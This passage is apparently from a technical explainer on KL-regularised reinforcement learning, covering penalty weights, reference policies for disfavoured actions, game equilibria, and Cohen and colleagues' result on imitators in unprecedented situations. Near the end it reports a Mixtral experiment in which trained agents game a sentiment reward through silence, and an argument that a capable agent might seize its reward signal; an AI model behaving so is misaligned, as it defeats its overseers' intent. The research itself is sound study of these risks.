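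In the example, later penalties now lower the value of the masked form by 8.29σ. The policy divides this by β, and the result, 8.29σ/β, does go to zero. The table compares the two methods for σ = β². Its last two columns give the probability that the finished reply earns the reward of 1.

| β | Slur, one weight | Slur, two weights | Reward earned, one weight | Reward earned, two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
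| 0.2 | 47% | 5.0% | 48% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 2.3% | 99% | 69% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 1.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |

The first two rows show how separating the weights can do harm. At β = 0.1, the values come from a weight of 0.01, at which the policy would nearly always add the note. The masked form therefore looks as good as the slur, and the two-weight policy chooses it 98% of the time. But that policy acts with a weight of 0.1, so it adds the note only 69% of the time. The shared-weight policy avoids this problem by writing the slur instead. A designer who used two weights with a moderate β would get few slurs but many useless replies.

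*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) shows that a policy's shortfall on the regularised objective equals the penalty weight β times its expected total KL divergence from the policy that is optimal for that objective. For small β, the two-weight policy in the example diverges from the shared-weight one by about 3.6 nats, so its shortfall is about 3.6β, which approaches zero as β does.

One could also set σ to zero, which means finding $Q^*$ and then acting on it with weight β. This would work just as well if only the policy mattered, and the proof of the theorem compares the two-weight policy with this one. Jhaveri and colleagues need a positive σ because they also want to estimate the whole distribution of returns, and the standard updates for that distribution may never converge without a penalty.

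### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a discount below 1 and a fixed reference. It also assumes that there is a constant $p>0$ such that, in every state and for every penalty weight, the reference gives a total probability of at least p to the actions with the highest regularised value. If σ/β goes to zero as β does, the policy in every state converges to the optimality-filtered reference:

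$$\pi_{\beta,\sigma}(a|s)\;\to\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}{\sum_{b\ \text{optimal}}\pi_{\text{ref}}(b|s)}\quad\text{if } a \text{ is optimal, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

This formula is for discrete actions. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the limit is the reference policy restricted to the set of optimal actions.

The constant p limits how far the penalty can lower a value. If the reference gives the best actions at least p, choosing among them never costs more than ln(1/p) nats in any state. Adding up the discounted costs over all later steps gives

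$$0\le Q^*(s,a)-Q_\sigma(s,a)\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma\ln\frac1p.$$

If the reference rules out some actions, $Q^*$ here means the best value reachable without them. With γ = 0.9 and p = 1 in 10,000, the limit on the loss is 83σ, about ten times the actual loss in the example. The policy divides the loss by β, so the result is proportional to (σ/β) ln(1/p), and σ has to shrink faster than β for it to go to zero. With σ = β, it would stay constant and the proof would fail. Once it has gone to zero, the policy behaves as if it used $Q^*$, and the one-step limit applies separately in each state.

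When actions are discrete, as tokens are, the assumption about p holds whenever the reference gives every action at least some fixed positive probability in every state. Jhaveri and colleagues call this a standard assumption. A designer can make ε arbitrarily small but must then hold it fixed. The rule ε = exp(−c/β), which gives the disfavoured action a fixed penalty c, falls outside the theorem because p goes to zero along with β. Under this rule, with σ = β², (σ/β) ln(1/p) stays at or above c.

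With continuous actions, the condition is much harder to meet. Any single angle typically has a reference probability of zero, so the assumption requires a whole range of angles exactly tied for the best value, which rules out a value function with one sharp peak. Convergence is also weaker for continuous actions. For separate actions, the policies converge in *total variation*, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions goes to zero. For continuous actions, they converge only *weakly*, meaning the average of every bounded continuous function of the action converges. The probability of a disfavoured range of angles might then fail to converge if the limit policy puts probability exactly on the edge of the range. Jhaveri and colleagues know of no proof that the shared-weight scheme's policies converge at all in continuous problems.

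### Actions with a reference probability of zero

The learned policy cannot take an action that has zero probability under the reference, however small the penalty weight β. Jhaveri and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the regularised values rise to the best values obtainable from actions that have positive probability under the reference. These may be lower than $Q^*$. They call a policy that reaches these values *reference-optimal*.

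The paper's example is a single choice of a number between 0 and 1, with a reward of 1 for exactly one half and 0 for anything else. A uniform reference policy has zero probability of drawing exactly one half, so the regularised value is 0 for every β, even though the true optimal value is 1. The paper adds that even advanced methods for continuous control could not do better, because their policies would almost surely never sample the best action.

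The loss also affects earlier decisions. Suppose the historian's model can offer either an exact transcription or a summary, and the transcription is worth more only because the model can later copy the slur. If the reference gives the slur a probability of zero, the value of offering the transcription falls, and the policy may choose the summary at the start. With any fixed positive ε, the policy chooses the transcription in the two-weight limit.

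### Using the reference to control a disfavoured action

The theorem's limiting policy depends only on $Q^*$ and the reference. According to an appendix to the paper, a designer can therefore predict the effect of changing the reference without knowing how the states are connected. For example, a uniform reference always leads to a policy that plays all optimal actions equally often. The shared-weight limit, by contrast, also depends on how actions lead from one state to another, and the appendix notes that it can vary a great deal between problems with the same $Q^*$.

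The same contrast appears if we change the reference in the historian's example. If the reference added a note half the time instead of once in 10,000, the limiting policy with a shared weight would write the slur 1.9% of the time instead of 98%. With two weights, the limiting policy writes it 1% of the time in both cases. With two weights, the designer can set the probability of the slur at the first move without checking what the reference does afterwards.

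The appendix proposes giving the action one wants to avoid the same very low probability in every state. By the theorem, the policy will then play it only where it is optimal. What happens in a given state depends on how the action's value compares with the others:

- If the disfavoured action is not optimal, its probability goes to zero.
- If it ties with other optimal actions, it keeps its share of the reference probability among them. A slur with ε of one in a million that ties with a reply at 20% gets a probability of about 5 in a million.
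- If it is the only optimal action, its probability goes to one, however small ε was.

The appendix says that where other optimal actions exist, the policy will play the disfavoured one "with much lower probability". This is true only if the reference gives at least one alternative a much higher probability than the disfavoured action. If the disfavoured action and its only alternative each have a reference probability of one in a million, the policy plays each half the time. If the alternative's probability is one in a billion instead, the policy plays the disfavoured action 99.9% of the time.

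The last outcome in the list shows how much the guarantee depends on the reward. As with a single choice, the size of the advantage does not matter in the limit, so the policy gives the historian the exact transcription when it is needed, but it also gives anyone else a slur whenever the reward favours one even slightly.

The appendix also describes the worst failure of the shared-weight limit. It occurs when, after the disfavoured action, it is optimal to follow the reference for the rest of the episode, so the action leads to no further KL penalty. The slur in the two-move example is such an action, because every ending after it is equally good.

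### Two small experiments

Jhaveri and colleagues tested the difference between the limits in a problem with three states and two actions. The reference policy gave each action a probability of one half, the discount factor was 0.9, and σ was β². They trained both kinds of policy with soft Q-learning, which learns regularised action values through repeated updates. The updates in this experiment were noisy.

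In one state, both actions were optimal. As β fell, the shared-weight policy settled on one of them, while the two-weight policy approached an even split. The policies agreed in the other two states. The shared-weight policy could act more evenly on average over the long run because it gave up variety in that one state.

With a uniform reference, the shared-weight policy for a single choice approaches a uniform distribution over the best actions as the weight vanishes. Over many steps, this holds only if the tied actions lead to equal later KL divergence from the reference. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses a uniform reference, omits this condition when it mentions the limit in passing, which is a common shorthand.

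The second experiment concerned the distribution of returns, which can differ between policies with the same average. In one state, the first action always led to a return of 2, and the second led to 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both actions are optimal, because optimality depends only on the expected return. A designer who wanted to avoid the gamble could give it a reference probability of 1%, and the two-weight limit would take it 1% of the time. The paper proves that, for separate actions, the distribution of returns under the two-weight policy converges to the distribution under the optimality-filtered reference.

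The experiment used a uniform reference policy. The researchers estimated the returns with estimation weights from 0.1 down to one billionth, and set the acting weight of the two-weight policy to the square root of the estimation weight. They ran everything at both 64-bit and 32-bit precision. The two-weight estimates approached the predicted distribution at both precisions. The shared-weight estimates also approached the returns of an optimal policy each time, but the policy was different at each precision.

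Rounding can explain a difference of this kind. Just above 2, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $2.4\times10^{-7}$ apart. If rounding separates the values of two tied actions by one such step, and the policy divides those values by a β of $10^{-9}$, the odds between the actions change by a factor of more than $10^{100}$. At the two-weight policy's acting weight of about 0.00003, the same step changes the odds by less than 1%. Jhaveri and colleagues note that their method still has some trouble with precision.

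### Errors in the values

Larger errors cause the same problem at larger values of β. If the estimated values of two tied actions are off by $e_1$ and $e_2$, the odds between them change by a factor of

$$e^{(e_1-e_2)/\beta}.$$

Suppose β is 0.01 and two actions have equal value. The reference policy gives the disfavoured action a probability ε of 1 in 10,000 and the other action the rest. With exact value estimates, the learned policy plays the disfavoured action 0.01% of the time. If the estimate for the disfavoured action is 0.05 too high and the other is 0.05 too low, the difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the disfavoured action by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the policy plays it 69% of the time. Reducing both errors to 0.023 would bring this down to 1%. To keep the odds within a factor of two of their intended value, each error must be at most 0.0035.

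Jhaveri and colleagues prove a general bound of the same kind. If no estimate is off by more than e, the total variation distance between the policies based on the estimated and exact values is at most $\sqrt{e/\beta}$. When e is less than half of β, the distance is also at most about 0.61 e/β. In the example with errors of 0.05, e/β is 5, so the first bound is above one and doesn't limit how much the policy can change.

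A small problem whose states and actions are all listed can meet such a requirement. Each round of updates to the value equations multiplies the largest error by γ, so with γ = 0.9, 76 rounds reduce an error of 10 to about 0.003. A neural network that learns values from samples has no such guarantee, and its errors may stop shrinking at some level. If β keeps falling below that level, the policy plays the action with the higher estimate, and ε no longer protects against the disfavoured action in a tie. Using two weights removes the effect of later KL penalties but does not prevent this, because the policy still divides every other error by β.

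### How small the weights must be

For the reward itself, there is a clear bound. Zhang considers problems with at most H steps, where p is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any action. If $V^*$ is the best achievable expected reward, then

$$V^*-\beta H\ln\frac1p\;\le\;V_\beta\;\le\;V^*.$$

The upper bound holds because penalties are never negative. The lower bound comes from an optimal policy that always picks the same action in a given state, since each choice then adds at most ln(1/p) nats of divergence. $V_\beta$ is the regularised policy's expected reward minus its expected penalties, so the expected reward alone is at least $V_\beta$. The penalty therefore lowers the expected reward by at most βH ln(1/p).

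For the two-move example with β = 0.01, the bound is 0.18, although the actual loss is close to zero. For a response of 200 tokens with β = 0.001 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.8, which is useless if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The argument gives a tighter bound if we use the reference probability of one particular best response. If each of its 200 tokens has a reference probability of one half, the loss is at most 0.14.

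The bound applies to a policy that uses the same β for estimating and acting, not to the two-weight policy, which failed to earn the reward in 31% of cases at β = 0.1. It also does not limit the probability of a disfavoured action that ties with another, because choosing between tied actions does not change the reward.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence for the policy itself. Jhaveri and colleagues describe their convergence result as qualitative and say that one cannot tell in advance which weights will bring the distribution of returns within a given distance of its limit. They leave a quantitative version to future work.

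The missing information is the gap g in value between the best actions and the rest. For a policy that uses $Q^*$ with weight β, the threshold for a single choice applies in each state. If the optimal actions have a total reference probability of 1%, β must be no more than about g/9.2 to guarantee that they get at least 99%. If g is 0.01, β can be at most about 0.001. The theorem assumes nothing about g, and in a problem with infinitely many states the gaps may become arbitrarily small, in which case no single β is small enough for all of them.

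In practice, β must be well below g, so that the policy drops actions that are slightly worse than the best. It must also be well above the errors in the estimated values, so that they don't break ties, and well above σ ln(1/p), so that later KL penalties don't matter. If the errors are as large as g, no β satisfies these requirements.

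## Two-player games: choosing among equally good strategies

In a game, the value of an action depends on the opponent, so the same action can be optimal against one opponent and a mistake against another.

Kuhn poker is a simple example. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each of the two players puts one chip in the pot and receives one card. The first player bets another chip or checks (declines to bet), and after a check the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call (match it) or fold (give up the pot). If nobody folds, the higher card wins. A bet with a jack is a bluff, because the jack can win only if the opponent folds.

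Suppose a designer wants the program to bluff as little as possible. With a jack, a first player who checks and then folds to any bet loses one chip. If the opponent always calls with a king and calls with a queen with probability q, the average result of a bluff is

$$\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac12\bigl[-2q+(1-q)\bigr]=-1+\tfrac12(1-3q).$$

Bluffing is better than checking if q is below one third, worse if it is above, and equally good if q equals one third. Against an opponent who calls with a queen 20% of the time, a bluff is worth 0.2 chips more than a check. As the penalty approaches zero, a program trained against that opponent would always bluff with a jack. The opponent could then profit by calling more often.

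### Equilibrium and exploitability

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither player can gain by being the only one to change policy. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium has the same average result. In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand at equilibrium.

*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. If $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ is the first player's average winnings, the exploitability is

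$$\max_{\pi_1'}u(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u(\pi_1,\pi_2').$$

This is the total the two players could gain if each switched to the best response to the other's current policy. It is zero only at an equilibrium.

Kuhn poker has infinitely many equilibria. In all of them, the second player calls with a queen one third of the time, which makes bluffing and checking equally good for a first player with a jack. The first player can bluff at any rate c from 0 to 1/3, but must then bet with a king at rate 3c and call with a queen at rate c + 1/3.

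When a program acts alone, any mixture of tied actions is equally good, but in a game the opponent can exploit the wrong mixture. A first player who bluffs with 3% of jacks but bets with half of all kings is not in equilibrium, because the opponent can gain by folding every queen to a bet. A designer therefore can't lower the bluffing rate without also adjusting how often the player bets with kings.

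### Which equilibrium the penalty selects

In regularised self-play, a program learns by playing against itself, and each player loses β of reward for every nat of divergence from a reference policy. If the references are fixed, both policies end up with the same exponential form as in the single-player case, except that each player's action values depend on the other's policy. This solution is usually not an equilibrium of the original game, so many programs reset the reference to the current policy from time to time, which lets them approach a true equilibrium. *NashPG* (2025) describes one such method.

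Leal (2026) conjectures in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* that self-play with resets ends at the equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the initial reference. With a uniform reference, this is the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Leal compared a self-play algorithm of this type with CFR+, a standard method for solving poker games, on 180 random games. In the 162 games where both methods converged, the self-play algorithm always reached the highest-entropy equilibrium, while CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94%.

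The rule remains unproved. Leal notes that known results on linear programming would lead one to expect it in games where each player moves once, but the question is open for games with several moves and a changing reference. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) gives a related result. If some equilibrium uses every action, and the learning process starts from a uniform policy and converges, it ends at the highest-entropy equilibrium.

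The rule has an awkward consequence for disfavoured actions. One of Leal's games gives the first player two risky moves and a safe one. At equilibrium, the player uses the second risky move twice as often as the first, so the three probabilities are p, 2p and 1 − 3p, for any p from 0 to 1/3. The player can therefore avoid the first risky move by always choosing the safe one (p = 0), and do no worse.

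Suppose the reference gives the first risky move a probability ε of one in a million and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Minimising the KL divergence over the equilibria gives

$$p=\frac{1}{3+(2/\varepsilon)^{1/3}}\approx0.8\%.$$

The disfavoured move is almost 8,000 times as common as in the reference, even though all three moves tie at equilibrium. If a single agent were making a one-step choice, the vanishing penalty would have kept the reference odds. Here the opponent adjusts until the disfavoured move is worth about 8.3β more than the safe one. This advantage still affects the probabilities as β goes to zero, as the later penalties do in a problem with many steps.

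The designer would need an ε of about 2 × 10<sup>−18</sup> to bring p down to one in a million this way. Making both risky moves rare is much easier. If each has a reference probability of one in a million, p is about 0.6 in a million.

### Steering towards a chosen equilibrium

In the September 2026 paper on steering, Leal tested whether a designer can use the reference policy to choose the equilibrium. The main experiments used Kuhn poker and four games in which each player moves once. Each game has a known line of equilibria, so Leal could describe each result with a single number. In Kuhn poker, this number is how often the first player bluffs with a jack.

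For each game, Leal chose nine target equilibria and ran the training with 20 random seeds. The reference stayed fixed at the target in one set of runs, while in another it started there and the program periodically updated it. Leal also tried fixed references outside the equilibrium set, made by mixing an equilibrium policy with a uniform one.

| Reference | Mean steering error | Median exploitability |
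|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the target | 0.002 | 0.00000001 |
| Started at the target, then updated | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| Fixed outside the equilibrium set | 0.012, measured from the predicted equilibrium | 0.08 to 0.25 |

In both runs, the policy ended at the reference's bluffing rate rather than the rate it started with. When Leal started the Kuhn policy at 5% bluffing with a reference at 30%, it ended at 30%, and with the two rates swapped, it ended at 5%.

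These games are very small, with 2 to 12 decision points, and the program calculated all values and gradients exactly instead of estimating them from sampled play. All the steering evidence comes from a single author. The lowest bluffing target was about 1%, so the experiments provide little evidence about a reference probability of one in a million.

### What happens to rare actions

An average error of 0.007 is small for a bluffing target of 30% but nearly a quarter of a target of 3%. In a separate test on Kuhn poker, Leal started the reference at 3% bluffing and varied how often the program updated it. With no updates, the policy stayed at 3%. With an update every ten iterations, the most frequent schedule, it drifted to 6.9%. Leal calls this drift mild, and it is small compared with the full range of equilibria, but it more than doubles the bluffing rate, which matters to a designer who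 wanted to discourage bluffing.

A larger failure occurred in the game with two risky moves and a safe one. When Leal asked for a probability of p = 0.32 on the first risky move, the policy with an updated reference settled near p = 0.19. The safe move has probability 1 − 3p, so the policy played safe about 44% of the time instead of the requested 4%. Exploitability was below 0.00000001, so the policy had reached an equilibrium, but not the one Leal had requested. A similar failure occurred in a sixth game, near one boundary of its two-dimensional set of equilibria. The mean error was 0.139 for the six targets nearest that boundary and 0.0012 for the other 15.

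Low exploitability is therefore no evidence that the reference has worked. With larger learning steps, training in one of the other games also produced near-equilibrium policies, but the equilibrium varied from seed to seed.

A designer will often not know a complete equilibrium policy, and may instead make the reference more cautious. Leal tried this in Kuhn poker, using an updated reference with a general tilt towards the safe action. The selection rule predicted a bluffing rate of 2.9%, but the policy bluffed 11.5% of the time. A reference built from the equilibrium with 10% bluffing did much better, ending at 10.7%. In the earlier study, Leal found a similar problem when the initial reference favoured or disfavoured betting in general. As the tilt towards betting increased, the selected bluffing rate rose and then fell, although the rule predicted a steady rise.

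Keeping a cautious reference fixed does not solve the problem, because if the reference is outside the equilibrium set, the penalty keeps pulling the policy away from equilibrium. For one such reference in Kuhn poker, Leal lowered the penalty weight from 2 to 0.35, and the median exploitability fell from 0.25 to 0.085. That is still more than the 0.056 chips per hand that the first player loses at equilibrium. At a weight of 0.25, training became unstable and exploitability rose to 0.195.

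In a game, each player keeps adjusting to the other, and without enough regularisation the two policies can cycle. This instability limits the approach that worked for a program acting alone, which was to let the penalty vanish. *The Curvature Shadow* (Leal, 2026) studied the effect in Kuhn poker with a uniform initial reference and regular updates. The highest-entropy equilibrium has a bluffing rate of 20.1%, but at a penalty weight of 0.5 the program settled at 18.0%.

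The difference is larger than one might expect because entropy changes very little near its maximum. If a policy's entropy is δ below the maximum, and κ is the curvature of entropy at its peak, the error in the bluffing rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{2\delta/\kappa}.$$

For Kuhn poker, δ was 0.00083 and κ was 4.0, which gives an error of 0.020. Reducing the penalty weight to 0.18 roughly halved the error. But at 0.10, the policies cycled, exploitability rose to 0.11, and the bluffing rate dropped to 0.3%. Someone who looked only at the bluffing rate might have mistaken this breakdown for successful avoidance.

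### Human play as the reference in Diplomacy

Researchers had already used reference policies to influence play in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which players reveal their moves simultaneously. They worked on the version in which players cannot send each other messages. Success in this version still depends on cooperation, and a program that learns only by playing against itself may develop conventions that people do not share.

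*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL. Its reference policy is a neural network trained to imitate human players. Before each move, the program searches for an approximate equilibrium in which every player's objective includes a KL penalty for departing from that network's policy.

The penalty weight affected both how well piKL played and how well it predicted human moves. The imitation network predicted human moves well but played weakly, and search without a penalty did the reverse. With a weight of 0.1, piKL matched the network's accuracy and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the network. With a weight of 0.001, piKL beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

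Jacob and colleagues also proved a bound for two-player zero-sum games in which both players move once, at the same time. If α is the smallest probability in a player's reference, then at the solution piKL converges to, the most that player could gain by switching policies is

$$\beta\ln\frac1\alpha.$$

A player cannot gain more reward by switching strategies than the penalty for always playing the rarest action in the reference, because each player's policy already maximises reward minus penalty. Making a disfavoured action rarer in the reference therefore weakens the guarantee, unless the designer also reduces β.

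The Diplomacy experiments are not a clean test of very rare actions because the program's search usually excluded the rarest moves. The program considered at most 30 likely moves per player, which it sampled from the imitation network.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended piKL to self-play training. It kept the human reference fixed throughout and replaced the single penalty weight with a range of weights, to represent players who follow human habits to different degrees. During most of a game, its agent, Diplodocus, modelled all players with weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 but chose its own moves with a weight of 0.0001. By contrast, Jhaveri and colleagues' two-weight method uses the smaller weight to estimate values and the larger one to act.

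The team tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Each game had one program and six people, so an average player would score about 14%. The two versions scored 27% and 26%, while an agent trained without human data scored 13%. The two versions also ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents, but Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error were too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best human players. In separate tests, agents trained without the penalty for departing from human play moved further from it as training continued, even when they started out imitating human players.

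In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) later trained a language model to imitate the policies that piKL computes. In a pool of five agents, the model won 22.3% of its games, compared with 20.5% for Cicero, an earlier Diplomacy agent that also used a form of piKL. The model was trained with 1.5% of Cicero's training data.

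## A reference policy learned from demonstrations

The Diplomacy programs took their reference policy from a neural network trained to imitate people, so nobody set its probabilities by hand. With such a reference, ε is the probability the network assigns to the disfavoured action. This can be far above or far below the rate at which those people would take it.

Suppose an archivist (the *demonstrator*) has answered thousands of requests like the historian's, and a model (the *imitator*) learns to reply by imitating those answers. The designer trusts the archivist and wants a policy trained for reward to stay close to the archivist's behaviour. But software can only compute the imitator's probabilities, so the KL penalty measures distance from the imitator.

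### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove in two lines that the two kinds of closeness can come apart. Let the archivist never write the slur, let the imitator write it with probability ε, and let the trained policy be identical to the imitator. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{archivist}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\approx\varepsilon,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=0,$$

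$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{archivist})=\infty.$$

The last divergence is infinite because the trained policy sometimes takes an action the archivist never takes. Shrinking ε brings the first divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but the last stays infinite.

Imitation training reduces only the first divergence. It raises the average log-probability of the archivist's real replies, and that average leaves out replies the archivist never writes. Lowering the slur's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million improves the average by only 0.001 nats per reply, but it doubles the KL divergence of a policy that always writes the slur, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. An imitator can therefore score almost perfectly in training with an ε that is a thousand times too high.

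### What a Bayesian imitator cannot rule out

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues shows that even an ideal learner has this problem in new situations, so a better learner with more data would not fix it there.

A *Bayesian imitator* keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. It weights each model by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted the demonstrator so far, then averages the models' predictions using these weights. The theorem uses a version called Solomonoff induction, in which the candidates are all the models that a computer program can express. Each extra bit of program length halves a candidate's initial weight, so simpler models start with more weight.

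The *description length* of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it, in some fixed programming language. A string of a million zeros has a short description, because a program can print "0" in a loop. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than the record itself.

In the theorem, trusted people choose the first actions and a trained policy chooses the later ones. An *unprecedented event* is any event that has not happened before and that a program could recognise in the history. One example in the paper is reaching a point where the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

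1. Take any candidate model of the archivist and write a modified version. It behaves identically until the event happens, and from then on it follows a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The modification adds some number of bits, Δ, to the program. They describe the event, the reward and a stopping point for the search for a good policy, plus a fixed amount of code. The modified version's initial weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
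3. Until the event happens, the two versions make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. Every candidate has a modified version. When the event first happens, the modified versions together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under the high-reward policy.

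Taking logarithms gives the cost of following the high-reward policy for the rest of the agent's life:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{high-reward policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\le\Delta\ln 2\approx0.69\,\Delta\text{ nats}.$$

The theorem as printed divides by ln 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound of 1.44 nats per bit.

If the modification takes 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of code, the imitator may give the high-reward behaviour a probability of only $10^{-301}$. A policy that always shows this behaviour then diverges from the imitator by 693 nats. That far exceeds a limit of 10 nats for one short reply, but an agent incurs it only once. A policy that diverges from its reference by 0.1 nats per token reaches the same total in about 7,000 tokens. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the 693 nats reduce the reward by only 0.69. The theorem is therefore a concern mainly for agents that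 run for a long time.

Cohen and colleagues concede that the stopping point is the hardest part of Δ to understand. It depends on the probability that the imitator gave to the whole history, which shrinks as the history grows. But the program only needs a rough value, and a few binary digits and an exponent are enough if the search only has to come within 10% of the best reward. The term therefore grows only with the logarithm of the history's length. For a history with probability one in $2^{10^{12}}$, for example, the exponent is a 40-bit number.

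More training data could also help by leaving only complicated events unprecedented, but the paper shows that this happens extremely slowly. The description length of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching step T is always unprecedented, and some very large numbers have short descriptions. After three billion steps, for example, the ten-billionth is still to come and takes only a few characters to specify. A policy can copy the imitator until such an event, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it on the switch. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

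The argument depends largely on two premises. The first is that nearly maximal reward is dangerous, because the reward is imperfect and a capable agent might earn the most by taking control of its own reward signal. If the reward were exactly right, an easy route to high reward would be welcome. The second is that real neural networks resemble Solomonoff induction, which no computer can carry out exactly. The paper cites Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they favour short programs, but it acknowledges that results from this theory may not hold in practice.

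Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, only optimal actions gain probability over the reference. This resembles the only-when-optimal guarantee and might suit a designer with a perfect reward. With an imperfect reward, a total variation limit is worse than a KL limit because an action with a reference probability of zero can still gain probability, even if the reference copies the archivist perfectly.

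### An experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, which had learned only to predict text. The trained policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, with Mixtral as its reference policy. Mixtral also wrote the student's lines. After each student reply, a separate model rated how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received that rating as a reward between 0 and 1. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

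The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty per token but could not find a weight that worked. With a low weight, the reward outweighed the penalty once the agent found a good strategy, and with a high one the agent never learned anything. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

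With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so the teacher could collect this reward many times in one conversation. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a transcript contains several silent exchanges, Mixtral predicts more silence, and continuing adds almost no divergence. The agents with 10 nats could not force silence every time, but they used nearly all their budget to move towards it.

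Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher that had departed less from Mixtral.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agents | Mixtral, 85% | Mixtral, 71% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agents | Mixtral, 89% | Mixtral, 96% |
| 10-nat against 20-nat agents | 10-nat, 82% | 10-nat, 86% |

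The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budgets. This halved the average divergence per token, from 0.08 to 0.04 nats for the 20-nat budget. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with the 10-nat budget and rose with the 20-nat budget. They conclude that engineers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

They also argue that the agents went further from human behaviour than one would expect from the budget. A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always choose something that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the reference policy. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. This is a guess about the training data, and the argument is strongest for an agent that is nearly always silent. If an agent is silent in half its conversations,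 the same conclusion requires the real frequency to be below about one in two billion.

Cohen and colleagues write that the experiment does not directly validate the theory, because both Mixtral and the training were too weak. It does show a policy redirecting an imitator, with little KL divergence from it, towards simple behaviour that the demonstrators would hardly ever show. This is not evidence that high-reward policies are simple in general. Silence is probably optimal for this reward, but that is not why it is simple.

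This 2024 result came from a handful of training runs on one base model. When the paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, Cohen and colleagues still described the evidence as making the theory "plausibly relevant in practice". They also state that all leading language models use a KL penalty towards a purely predictive model, but Lambert notes in course material from 2026 that training on automatically checkable answers often omits the penalty.

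### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), changes the imitator rather than the penalty. This imitator also keeps weighted candidate models, but instead of averaging them, it gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible candidate assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

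Here is how this would work with three candidate models of the archivist.

| Candidate | Weight | Slur reply | Plain reply | Ask the archivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never copies slurs | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | – |
| Rarely copies them | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.99 | – |
| Often copies them | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.80 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 0.0029 | 0.9971 | – |
| Lowest probability | | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

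A policy that always writes the slur has a KL divergence of 5.8 nats from the average, so a KL budget of that size allows it. No KL budget is large enough to allow it when the reference is the minimum. If the slur is the right reply for the historian, the archivist may still get to write it, because one request in five goes to a person.

A cutoff α determines which candidates count as plausible. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all candidates that are at least as probable, including itself. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if α is below δ times the true model's initial weight, the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the archivist would, and therefore

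$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{imitator})\ge\mathrm{KL}(\text{trained}\,\|\,\text{archivist}).$$

A policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the archivist, which is not guaranteed with an ordinary imitator. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator asks for help less often as it learns. The 2021 paper proves that the sum, over all time, of the cubes of its probabilities of asking has a finite expected value. In the paper's toy example, an imitator helps a travel agency employee choose restaurants for three demanding clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which involved a client's request, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No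 client quit in any of the 20 runs.

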